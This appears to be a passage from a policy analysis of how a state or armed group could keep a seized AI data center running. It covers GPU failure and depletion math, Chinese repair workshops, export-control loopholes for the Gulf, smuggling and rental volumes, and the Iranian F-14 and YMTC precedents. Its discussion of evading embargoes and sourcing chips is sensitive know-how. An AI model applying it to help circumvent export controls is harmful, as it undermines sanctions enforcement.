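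The formula applies only if a dead GPU affects nothing else, but that GPU may share a server with seven healthy ones or belong to a much larger unit. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes one such unit, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72. This rack holds 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in 18 compute trays of four, along with nine switch trays and a single liquid-cooling system. If one failure idles a group of n GPUs, the share still in use is e^(−nλt). The table gives that share after three years, with a 1 percent failure rate as an optimistic assumption.

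| What one dead GPU idles | 9% die a year | 3% die a year | 1% die a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only itself | 76% | 91% | 97% |
| A tray of four | 34% | 70% | 89% |
| A server of eight | 12% | 49% | 79% |
| A rack of 72 | Almost none | 0.2% | 12% |

The lower rows describe an operator who never opens a machine. If eight servers each have one dead GPU, a technician can take one apart and use its seven good GPUs to complete the others. Doing this across a site brings the operator back to the top row, and the stripped servers also yield power supplies, drives, fans and network cards. Swapping GPUs would work less well on the GB300, where each GPU shares a module with another. If technicians can only swap whole modules, 58 percent of the GPUs would still be in use after three years at the 9 percent rate.

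A single GPU failure is unlikely to stop a whole rack, because an operator can probably remove the affected tray and run the rest. Shared systems are a bigger concern, because a coolant leak or power fault can stop all 72 of the rack's GPUs until someone fixes it. The seizer would need parts that fit that particular rack.

Technicians can also repair dead GPUs with stripped parts, if memory from a GPU with a broken circuit board can be moved to one with a working board. If they can repair a share r of the dead chips, the loss rate falls from λ to λ × (1 − r). At the 9 percent annual loss rate, repairing half of the dead chips would leave 87 percent of the fleet working after three years.

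The calculation also assumes that λ stays constant. *AIReSim* (2026), which presents a simulator of cluster failures, explains that hardware failures tend to follow a bathtub curve, with many at the start, few in the middle and many again at the end. Someone who took over a new or old site would therefore face more failures than someone who took over one in between.

Stripping some units for parts doesn't help when every unit has the same defect. Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs, ran for nearly seven years. In that time its operators had to rework the GPUs three times, twice for the mechanical assembly and once for the circuit boards, according to *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020). An operator cut off from the manufacturer would struggle to do that for thousands of Blackwell chips. A seizer who ran the cooling badly would probably also raise the failure rate λ.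 *SSH-Net* (2026), which models failures in Titan's records, shows that GPUs in the top section of a cabinet failed sooner than those at the bottom, and earlier researchers had linked GPU reliability on the machine to heat.

### Training and inference

Losing a few percent of the chips matters far more to a training run than to a service that answers questions. In the usual method of training, all the GPUs exchange results at every step, so if one stops, the rest stop too, and the job restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model in progress. Salpekar and colleagues lost only 3 to 5 percent of their training time to these interruptions with 32,000 GPUs. With 100,000, they expected a failure every 18 minutes and restarts of up to ten minutes, which would leave 44 percent of the time for training. They redesigned the software so that a fault stops only one group of GPUs, which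 raised that share to 80 percent.

A seizer probably wouldn't have that software, but a smaller job needs it less. Its main problem would be spares. Lablup's cluster used 60 servers for training and kept three in reserve, about 5 percent. Cui and colleagues calculated that operators of larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cover GPU failures. If a site starts with a share s of its chips in reserve and can't add more, the reserve lasts

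t = −ln(1 − s) / λ.

A 5 percent reserve of spare GPUs would last about seven months at the 9 percent annual loss rate and 20 months at 3 percent. After that, the operator would have to reorganize the job to run on fewer GPUs, and it would continue more slowly. Even at the higher rate, only about 2 percent of the chips would fail during a three-month run.

Chips that slow down without failing are harder to deal with, because the other chips must wait for them at each step. Operators of the Lablup cluster repeatedly left some servers out of training jobs for this reason, and three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions. *AIReSim* also cites earlier work in which a small proportion of servers caused most of the systematic failures. A seizer could therefore avoid much of the trouble by retiring the worst few percent of its machines, if it could identify them.

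Inference is easier to protect because the requests are usually independent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that uses a model to transcribe millions of scanned pages, each as a separate request. The system retries a failed page up to three times, and a page that fails for good does not affect other documents. A site doing this work loses about a tenth of its capacity when it loses a tenth of its chips. Faults are more disruptive for the largest models, because each running copy spreads over many chips and one fault can stop the whole copy. *ReviveMoE* is designed largely to shorten that interruption. The other copies keep running, though, and a seizer short of healthy racks could run a smaller model.

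### Nvidia's refusal and the Shenzhen workshops

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. Nvidia told CNBC in response that data centers built from smuggled products were "a losing proposition, both technically and economically," because data centers need service and support, which it provides only for authorized products (Newsio, 2025). The company later said diverted products would get "no service, support, or updates" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*).

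Nvidia was talking about smuggled chips. Chips in a seized data center would have arrived legally, but the result would probably be similar for a foreign seizer. Nvidia is unlikely to honor the owner's warranty and support contract for someone who took the building by force. American export controls could also bar it from sending parts, and they already prevent it from repairing or replacing restricted products in China.

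Nvidia has an interest in making its chips sound useless without its support. When its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called smuggled chips a "dead end" in June 2026, The Next Web (2026) described the phrase as strategic because it both reassured Washington and discouraged buyers.

China's repair industry is good evidence that the manufacturer's support can be replaced, at least in part. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes about a dozen small companies there that repair Nvidia AI chips, mostly H100s and A100s. One owner had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years, began on AI chips in late 2024 and was fixing up to 500 a month by July 2025. His company tests its repairs in a room that can hold 256 servers, where it reproduces the customer's data center. It charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $2,800) per GPU.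 A second company says it can repair up to 200 a month and charges about 10 percent of the original price.

The two companies together claim they can repair 8,400 GPUs a year, nearly as many as the 8,600 or so that a site with 100,000 GPUs would lose in its first year at the 9 percent rate. Repairing all of those losses would cost $24 million at the top of the first company's price range. Buying the same number of used H100s would cost about seven times as much at the $18,500 each that Cao and colleagues list, or about ten times as much at Barkr's higher resale prices. The companies, which spoke anonymously, supplied the capacity figures themselves, and neither stated how many of its repairs succeed or last.

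The workshops can test software, replace fans and broken parts, and find and repair faults in memory and circuit boards. Tom's Hardware adds that they can probably replace small components and resolder a GPU to its board. They can't fix a cracked processor or a GPU whose layers have separated inside the package, though both are fairly rare. The report described work on H100s and A100s, and a liquid-cooled Blackwell rack could be considerably harder to repair. A seizer outside China would have to send its chips there or hire people who can do these repairs, and either could depend on Beijing's attitude to the seizure.

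People in the repair trade expect GPUs to fail sooner than the depletion formula predicts. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on how hard its owner runs it. At a constant failure rate of 9 percent a year, almost two thirds would still be working after five years without repair. The workshops' view may be skewed because they mostly see broken chips, but some of these GPUs have run around the clock for years without official maintenance, and a seized site might treat its machines the same way. The workshops' experience nevertheless shows that Chinese operators can keep H100s running for years without the manufacturer's help, whether they lost it or never had it.

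*SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 newly introduced accelerators whose operators had trained their software to work around faults. Between March and July 2025, the share of hardware failures that the software resolved without human help rose from 43 to 98 percent. The time needed to repair a broken server still depended mainly on the outside supplier's servicing schedule. Such software can keep a job running while healthy machines remain, but someone eventually has to repair the broken ones.

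### Drivers, firmware and staff

An installed driver keeps working after the support contract ends, but the seizer stops receiving fixes, and new hardware needs many of them. According to *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on interruptions to training, specialized training hardware requires frequent bug fixes, urgent security patches, and firmware and driver updates. During the Llama 3 run, maintenance of this kind interrupted training at least once a day.

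Some fixes can only come from the company that made the part. During Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a firmware bug switched storage drives to read-only mode. Early users of the B200 found that some of their programming tools didn't yet support the latest version of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for writing GPU software. A site seized in its first months might be stuck with faults like these. A site full of H100s would be in a better position, because other users have already found most of the bugs and the operator could stop updating the software. That is practical for someone who runs the same model every day, but harder when a new model needs a newer driver. Unpatched security holes would also build up, though cutting the site off from the internet would reduce that risk.

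Remote shut-off would be a separate protection, but Nvidia denies that it has one. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported that Nvidia's tracking software contains no kill switch. Months earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over fears that its H20 chips could be turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025).

Staff could be harder to replace than parts. Two Nvidia engineers, Hoffman and Smith (2026), point out in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that with more than 10,000 GPUs, even a 0.01 percent failure rate guarantees a failure every day. Most of these failures are routine. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times during the 54 days of the Llama 3 run because its software handled the rest.

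Unusual faults take expertise to diagnose. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions, caused by GPUs that silently produced wrong numbers, to seven servers, and each investigation took from several hours to several days. Lablup's cluster had a storage bottleneck that appeared only when about 60 servers ran together. Diagnosing it took five organizations, including the storage supplier and Nvidia's Korean subsidiary, and a foreign seizer would probably lose the help of both.

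A seizer would need technicians who can swap GPUs and handle liquid cooling, engineers for the network and storage, and people who understand the drivers and the software that assigns work to the machines. A large training run would also require engineers who know the training code. Chip specialists alone would not be enough, since none of Delta's eight system-wide outages during the study came from a GPU. Networks caused three, file systems two, maintenance two, and a tornado one.

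The seizer's best option is to keep the existing staff, who know the site. A host government might keep them with good pay if many are its own citizens. An invader would have more trouble because foreign engineers would try to leave, and those who stayed could do a lot of damage without anyone noticing for weeks. The seizer might also lose the automation that lets a small staff run the site. Meta's training jobs, for example, depend on the company's private cloud to find replacements for failed GPUs, and a company with many data centers may run such a system from another location. In that case, anyone who seized one of its buildings would have to build a substitute before starting a large job.

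## Getting new chips after a seizure

Repairs can keep a captured fleet running for years, but only a few companies can make new accelerators. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on sale, AMD is a distant second, and Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers. Nearly all of these chips use processors made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company, and high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. A seizer cut off from these firms would find no comparable supplier outside China.

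Washington can cut off that access even though most of the manufacturing happens in Asia. American export law has a provision called the foreign direct product rule, which extends it to goods made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in plants that depend on American equipment. Every advanced chip plant does, so a processor can need an American license to travel from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi. The law also covers reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, in which equipment already abroad changes its user or purpose. A rule on AI chips issued in November 2026 kept the worldwide reach of the direct product rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

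### The rules for the Gulf in late 2026

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 19, 2026. Older license requirements remained in force in the meantime. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists Saudi Arabia among the countries covered by these requirements, which also applied to the Emirates.

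In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, does not make clear whether this means 35,000 each or 35,000 in total. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes the sale as enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country, which fits 35,000 each better. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years. Before July 2026, only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42.

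The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements," which the department did not publish. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute urged the department to publish them, partly so that other buyers would know what to expect.

In July 2026 Washington went much further for the Emirates. The new rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), puts the country in the same export category as close American allies. It still requires a license for advanced chips going to the Emirates, but exempts these buyers:

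- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its cloud business, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027 unless the Commerce Department gives notice otherwise. If they haven't become American companies by then, they must apply to keep the exemption. Just Security describes the Emirati government and G42 as having "near-unfettered access" to American AI technology, and says the security conditions on earlier shipments no longer apply to firms like G42. Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones, still need permission.

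The November 2026 rule mostly concerns China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets license requirements for data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Its summary includes no change to the Emirati exemptions. Saudi buyers still need licenses.

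### Whether the rules mention seizure

The July rule doesn't mention seizure or nationalization. The unpublished conditions on the 2025 licenses might, but they no longer govern new sales to G42.

The July rule could permit a seizure by the host. It exempts a chip from licensing if the final recipient and all its users are approved, and Emirati government agencies are approved. If the armed forces took over Microsoft's machines in Abu Dhabi, the chips would pass from one approved user to another, so the rule, read literally, would require no license for the transfer and would let the armed forces keep ordering more. Handing the site to a state-owned company would require approval. General bans on certain uses and users would still apply in either case, but Washington would probably have to change the rule to impose an embargo.

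The Commerce Department could quickly remove the government agencies from the list and leave the American companies on it, so their remaining sites would keep receiving chips. It could use the same process as for the July rule, which it issued without a public comment period, as the export control statute allows, and made effective four days before publication. The November rule allowed shipments already on their way to arrive within 30 days. If chips were reaching the Emirates at the 500,000 a year that the press reported, a similar allowance could let in about 41,000 more.

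The November rule comes closer to covering a seizer, because it applies to whoever possesses the hardware. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this includes a data center operator that had no part in importing the chips. A seizer would need an American license to start renting a captured site to Chinese companies, but not to use the machines itself, unless it came from an embargoed country.

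### Chinese chips

Huawei is the most likely replacement supplier. In 2025 Just Security cited public reports that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer, would make about 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips that year and 100,000 of the newer 910C. By commonly published specifications, a 910C has about a third of the raw speed of Nvidia's B200 and a 910B about a seventh, so the year's output would equal about 76,000 B200s, or 15 percent of one year's planned supply for Abu Dhabi. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, which would equal about 200,000 B200s, or 40 percent of that supply.

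Very few of Huawei's AI chips leave China. The first announced deployment abroad, in Malaysia in 2025, involved 3,000 chips, equivalent to at most 1,000 B200s, or less than a day's worth of the planned Emirati supply. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has since said the company has no plan to export AI chips on a large scale because it can't meet demand at home, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 percent, citing a shortage of components. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, depend on mostly the same factories.

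Huawei does want foreign customers eventually. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* cites reports that it is exploring Malaysia and Egypt, and that it has moved the launch of its next flagship chip forward to early 2027. A foreign buyer would compete for chips with Chinese customers such as DeepSeek, an AI developer. According to the same article, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data center in Inner Mongolia. By the makers' ratings for eight-bit calculations, those equal about 36,000 B200s.

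Xu left open the possibility that countries with an urgent need may still get limited quantities. A Gulf government that had just broken with Washington would have such a need, and Beijing might see supplying it as a political opportunity. But to replace 100,000 B200s, Beijing would have to send 300,000 910Cs, half of Huawei's 2026 target, while Chinese companies were short of chips.

Huawei's chips would also be less useful than their ratings suggest. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still do most of their training on Nvidia chips and use Huawei's mainly for inference. A seizer that used both kinds of chip would have to maintain two sets of software and could not easily combine the chips in one training run. Huawei chips would be a reasonable substitute for a government that only wanted to run finished models, if it could get enough of them.

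### Smuggling

China's experience is the best guide to how many chips smuggling can supply. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the 140,000 chips were mostly H100s or weaker, they equaled at most about 70,000 B200s, or 14 percent of one year's planned supply for Abu Dhabi.

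The Financial Times report of at least $1 billion in restricted chips over three months in 2025 gives a similar result. At the $75,000 that Cao and colleagues list for a B200, $1 billion would buy about 13,000 chips. That rate would supply 53,000 a year, or 11 percent of the plan. The two estimates cover different periods and use different methods, so their agreement may be partly luck, but neither suggests that smugglers could fill a gigawatt campus.

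Prosecutors have found much smaller amounts. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas by Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner, in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 5,300 to 6,400 chips, equivalent to about 3,000 B200s. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over a scheme that included 400 older A100s. Court cases reveal only what investigators found, so they provide a minimum but little indication of the total.

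A seizer would probably have a harder time getting new chips than China does. Chinese smugglers serve hundreds of buyers through many small companies, and investigators often don't know where the chips end up. A captured data center has a known address, and Nvidia and the American government would be watching for orders that might be headed there. Nvidia's newest chips also come in racks that are much harder to hide than single cards.

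The host's location could help it get new chips. The July rule describes the Emirates as a critical commercial and logistics hub, where the Commerce Department keeps an export control officer who works with local authorities to stop diversion. After a seizure, those authorities might help the smugglers instead. Because the Diffusion Rule ended, buyers in most countries can also order advanced chips without a license, and a middleman there could illegally send them on to the host.

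The US government has tried to close some of these routes. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips in the early 2020s. All four now face the license requirement, except for companies based in the United States whose suppliers report their shipments. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and a lower export status, so a neighbor would risk its own chip supply by helping whoever seized the data center.

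### Renting computing power abroad

A seizer might not need to import chips if it could rent them elsewhere. Chinese companies did this on a large scale in Southeast Asia, on the understanding that American law restricted shipping chips to them but not renting them chips located elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security now says that some of those arrangements already needed a license under rules from 2023, a claim that Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

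The November rule sets a limit for customers from arms-embargoed countries, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A data center needs a license to give them more than a set amount of computing power, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. The limit applies to each data center, or to a group of them linked to share work. From any one of these, an Iranian invader of the Emirates could therefore rent without a license the equivalent of less than 1 percent of a site with 100,000 H100s. (Separate sanctions would probably stop it from renting even that much.)

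The limit doesn't apply to Emirati or Saudi customers, so a Gulf government that seized a data center at home could still rent computing power in other countries. Washington could use sanctions law to order American cloud companies to refuse it service. Foreign cloud companies would be harder to stop. WilmerHale doubts that existing law lets the bureau regulate rented computing power as broadly as the new rule does. Congress considered a bill to grant that authority but never passed it.

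Price and availability would limit a Gulf government's chip rentals more than the law would. At the September 2026 price of $6.75 an hour for a B200, renting 500,000 of them would cost about $30 billion a year, as much as building all of Stargate UAE. Renting 100,000 would cost $5.9 billion a year, which the Emirates could afford, but few providers had that many chips free during the 2026 shortage. A provider can also end the contract or inspect the renter's work, so a government that seized a data center to escape foreign control would be accepting that control again.

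### How much the routes could replace

The table compares these amounts with the 500,000 chips a year planned for Abu Dhabi, counting two H100s as one B200.

| Route | Amount | Approximate B200 equivalent | Share of one year's planned supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2025 deployment in Malaysia | 3,000 chips | 1,000 at most | 0.2% at most |
| All 910Cs Huawei planned for 2026 | 600,000 chips | 200,000 | 40% |
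| Smuggling into China in 2024, median estimate | 140,000 chips | 70,000 at most | 14% at most |
| Hao Global case | $160 million | 3,000 | 0.6% |
| Rental without a license by a customer from an embargoed country | 750 H100s per data center or group of linked data centers | 375 | Under 0.1% |

Smuggling looks smaller against the planned supply than against the number of chips approved. When Washington licensed G42 and Humain in November 2025, it approved only 35,000 chips for each company, on the more likely reading, and smugglers were probably moving more than that into China in a year. But the largest amounts in the table are totals for all buyers, most of them Chinese, so a seizer would get only a fraction.

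How many chips it would need depends on what it wants from the site. Suppose it holds 100,000 B200s, which is about what 200 megawatts would support at the Middle East Institute's figure of 500,000 chips per gigawatt. If a of them must be replaced each year to sustain N chips with a working life of L years, then

a = N / L.

If chips have a four-year life, the site needs 25,000 new ones a year. Replacing only the chips that fail would take 9,000 a year at the pessimistic failure rate of 9 percent. Epoch AI estimated that the world's computing power was growing 3.3-fold a year, so to keep its share, the seizer would have to add the equivalent of 230,000 B200s in the first year.

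| Aim | New B200s needed in the first year | Compared with smuggling into China |
|---|---|---|
| Replace dead chips | 9,000 | 13% |
| Renew the fleet every four years | 25,000 | 36% |
| Keep the same share of world computing power | 230,000 | More than three times |

Smuggling might therefore keep a 200-megawatt site working, especially if local technicians repaired some of the failed hardware, but it would supply far too few chips to keep the site competitive. A one-gigawatt site would need 125,000 new chips a year just to replace its fleet every four years.

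A host planning to seize its American tenants' data centers could also stockpile chips beforehand by ordering as many as it was allowed to. The July rule sets no limit on how many the government and G42 can buy. A year of deliveries at the planned rate would bring in as many chips as seven years of smuggling at the 2024 estimate. But stockpiled chips would become outdated in storage, and large orders would attract attention if there weren't enough finished buildings to hold the chips.

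### Who the embargo binds

All of this applies to a foreign host that depends on American export licenses. The US government needs no export license at home. It could buy chips as an ordinary customer, or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies put government orders first. Nvidia would have little reason to refuse its own government. TSMC is mostly outside American jurisdiction, but it would have little reason to stop making Nvidia's chips.

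If a domestic armed group seized a site in Texas, selling it chips wouldn't be an export, so export law wouldn't stop Nvidia from supplying it. Nvidia would presumably refuse anyway, and the government would make sure of it. But suppliers would keep refusing only while they expected the group to lose. If the group won and became the government, it would have authority over the suppliers.

The same thing could happen faster abroad. The July rule approves Emirati government agencies without naming who runs them, so officers who seized power in Abu Dhabi could claim the exemption. Whether they got any chips would depend on whether the US government recognized them.

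An invader from an embargoed country already faces the full set of restrictions, so it would lose no licenses by seizing a site. Iran has no large chip industry to supply replacements. China could bring its own chips and technicians to a captured site, but the chips would have to come out of a supply that doesn't meet Chinese demand.

### The exporter's resolve

The United States would also have to maintain an embargo despite its other interests. Earlier estimates of equipment costs imply that a year's supply for Abu Dhabi is worth $21 billion to $24 billion, most of it revenue for American companies. The Emirates hosts American forces, supported Washington in the war with Iran and, according to the July rule, has invested more than $1 trillion in the United States.

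The Emirates has already used these advantages with some success. Just Security found that, in return for the July rule, Emirati officials had reportedly promised only that G42 would become an American company, mostly owned by American investors. The Emirates appeared to make no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its ties with China or Russia. Just Security also noted that, before the 2025 approvals, the Emirati national security adviser had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the Trump and Witkoff families, though it did not establish that the purchase influenced the approvals.

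A seizure could also be hard to recognize. The Emirati government might requisition machines during a war and pay rent, or force a tenant to sell to a local partner. If American customers kept some access, Washington might object and then negotiate. A host that attacked American staff or gave the chips to China would be much more likely to face an embargo.

Washington's response would be hard to predict from its recent decisions. It announced the end of the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, took another six months to approve the sales to G42 and Humain, exempted the Emirati government in July 2026 and tightened controls on other countries that November. In announcing the November rule, the Commerce Department attributed it to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale took as a sign of disagreement between agencies. According to Just Security, the Emirati exemption could be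 vulnerable if relations in the region shift or leadership in Washington changes.

If the US government took six months to decide on an embargo, 250,000 chips could arrive at the planned delivery rate. Smugglers would need more than three years to bring in that many at the rate estimated for China in 2024. Lifting the embargo early would also help the seizer, which could then fill the captured building with the newest chips.

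## Equipment cut off from its supplier: Iran's F-14s and China's chipmaking tools

No one is known to have seized a large AI data center and run it for years against its suppliers' wishes. The best evidence on the effects of a long cutoff comes from equipment that its holders bought legally and then had to maintain without the maker's help. Iran has kept the American F-14 fighters it bought before its 1979 revolution, and Chinese chip factories have run American machines without American engineers since October 2022.

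### Iran's F-14s

The F-14 Tomcat is a fighter that the American company Grumman built for the U.S. Navy around a long-range radar and the Phoenix missile. Iran, then under the Shah, ordered 80. NewsX's *How Much Does F-14 Jets Cost?* (2026) puts the price at about $2 billion, including hundreds of missiles, pilot training and long-term support, and reports that 79 aircraft arrived before the revolution. The support ended in 1979. American technicians left Iran early that year, and Washington stopped shipping military parts after Iranian students seized the U.S. embassy in November.

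Iraq invaded in September 1980. Accounts of Iran's air operation in the first days of the war list 60 F-14s, about three quarters of those delivered, and credit F-14 crews with at least a dozen Iraqi aircraft that month. One Western estimate from 1984 was that Iran could fly only 15 to 20, mostly by taking parts from the others. But 25 flew over Tehran together in February 1985, so that estimate may have been too low. Historians who later interviewed Iranian crews argue that the F-14s stayed in regular service throughout the war, although shortages sometimes grounded much of the fleet. Outsiders had little way to check how many could fly, and Iran had good reason to exaggerate.

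If 25 is roughly right, the fleet shrank by two thirds in six years, a half-life of about 3.6 years. That is less than half the 7.7 years calculated earlier for a GPU fleet losing 9 percent a year, though the flypast probably left some airworthy jets on the ground. Combat and accidents account for part of the loss. At that rate, Iran would have had one F-14 left by about 2002, but it was still operating F-14s in 2026. The decline slowed because Iran could choose how many to keep flying.

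Stripping grounded aircraft explains much of this. Suppose a holder starts with N aircraft, keeps n of them flying, and can't get a particular part anywhere else. If the part lasts L years in service, the supply runs out after

t = N × L / n

years. With 79 aircraft, 20 of them flying and a part that lasts five years, that is about 20 years. For the same part to last 47 years, from 1979 to 2026, each one would have to survive about 12 years of service. Iran could stretch L by flying less, and some parts wear out much faster than others, so stripping alone was probably not enough.

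NewsX lists smuggled parts and Iranian-made replacements as the other two sources. Iran also developed its own long-range missile, the Fakour-90, to replace the Phoenix. Its navy likewise took parts for its American Sea Stallion helicopters from the ones that U.S. forces abandoned in the desert during the failed hostage rescue of 1980.

For years, the Pentagon sold surplus equipment to the public, including F-14 parts, and some of it reached buyers working for Iran. The U.S. Navy retired its F-14s in 2006. The Pentagon suspended sales of their parts in early 2007, almost three decades after the cutoff. Congress banned such sales a year later, and contractors shredded retired aircraft so that nobody could strip them. The Reagan administration had also undermined the embargo in 1985 and 1986 by secretly selling Iran missiles and missile parts, although these were not for the F-14.

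It is unclear how many of Iran's F-14s can still fly, according to NDTV's *Tomcats Down?*. In 2025 Israel released footage of strikes on two F-14s parked outside their shelters at Mehrabad airport in Tehran. Those two may already have been out of use, since an air force would normally shelter its working fighters first. In March 2026 Israel struck the facilities at Isfahan airport where Iran stored others, but it did not say how many aircraft it destroyed there.

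Iran therefore lost most of its usable F-14s within a few years, along with any chance of buying more. It also never got the better engines and radar that the U.S. Navy later added to its own F-14s. But it kept a small force of capable interceptors for decades, and Israeli bombs threatened that force far more than the shortage of parts did.

### American engineers leave YMTC

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), in Wuhan, is China's largest maker of NAND flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives. Manufacturers make this memory denser mainly by stacking more layers of memory cells. In October 2022, YMTC lost much of its American support under a new U.S. rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). One provision limited the support "U.S. persons" could give to chip development or production at certain Chinese factories,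 or fabs, without a license. For flash memory, the controls applied to chips with 128 or more layers.

The three big American toolmakers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, began withdrawing staff within days. They had been sending employees to customers' fabs to help tune the manufacturing process, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. KLA and Lam pulled out dozens of technicians and paused upgrades to their machines, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*. S&P Global reported that KLA stopped servicing Chinese lines that made advanced chips, and that Applied Materials expected to lose about $400 million in sales in one quarter.

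One of Bloomberg's sources thought YMTC could probably keep some production lines going on stockpiled components, but Tom's Hardware predicted "No More 3D NAND" in the headline of *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*. The early effects seem to have been serious, since newspapers reported in early 2023 that YMTC was cutting about a tenth of its staff and delaying its second fab.

That prediction was wrong. YMTC processed about 1.29 million wafers (the silicon discs on which fabs make chips) in 2024 and 1.77 million in 2025, up 37 percent, according to The Korea Herald's *China's YMTC closes in on NAND leaders as Korea moves upmarket*. The newspaper expected nearly 2 million in 2026. TechNode's *YMTC NAND market share climbs to 13% as global competition intensifies* (2026) puts the company's share of the world market at 13 percent, up from 8 percent a year earlier. YMTC also passed the technical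 limit that the rule was meant to enforce, and now makes chips with about 270 to 294 layers, compared with 321 for SK Hynix and 286 for Samsung.

YMTC replaced much of its American equipment with Chinese machines. Chinese tools usually make up 15 to 30 percent of the equipment in a Chinese fab but about 45 percent at YMTC, according to Telepolis.pl's *Chiny zwiększają obroty. Planowane są dwa kolejne zakłady w Wuhan*. The company has bought more than half the equipment for its third fab from Chinese suppliers. It is aiming for as much as 70 percent in a fourth, according to Wang (2026) in *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*. Chinese fabs have also bought used machines and parts from dealers abroad, but it is hard to establish how much of this reached YMTC.

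It helped that YMTC makes flash memory. Chinese toolmakers are weakest in lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a wafer. Flash memory is built by stacking layers, which depends less on lithography than on etching deep, narrow holes and depositing thin films, and Chinese tools do both well. The remaining uncertainty is yield, the share of chips that work. Telepolis.pl suggests that YMTC might not build its later fabs if the third one's yield disappoints.

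The withdrawal still hurt YMTC, which lost the engineers who had helped tune its production lines. In 2022, American export controls also ended its chance to supply Apple. Its output might have grown faster without the controls. But it kept its existing lines and went on expanding, and the pressure gave it a strong reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers that will be harder for Washington to cut off.

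### The servicing that continues

The American withdrawal was only a partial cutoff because Dutch and Japanese toolmakers stayed. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that no American ally had placed comparable limits on supplying tools and services to blacklisted Chinese firms. YMTC was among the 30 largest Chinese customers of all five leading toolmakers, three of them American, from 2022 to 2024, though that period begins nine months before the rule.

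The most important foreign supplier is ASML, a Dutch company that dominates lithography. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, and the Netherlands has kept them out of China since 2019. Chinese fabs instead use ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose each wafer several times. This is slower and ruins more chips, but it is how SMIC makes processors for Huawei.

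*Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025) reports that, with help from allied suppliers, SMIC's most advanced fab kept running, added capacity and improved its yields after it lost all American technology. McGuire, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who had worked on American export controls, gave this account to Congress. The House committee found only limited growth in China's advanced processor capacity since 2020. Both accounts can be true if the growth was from a small base.

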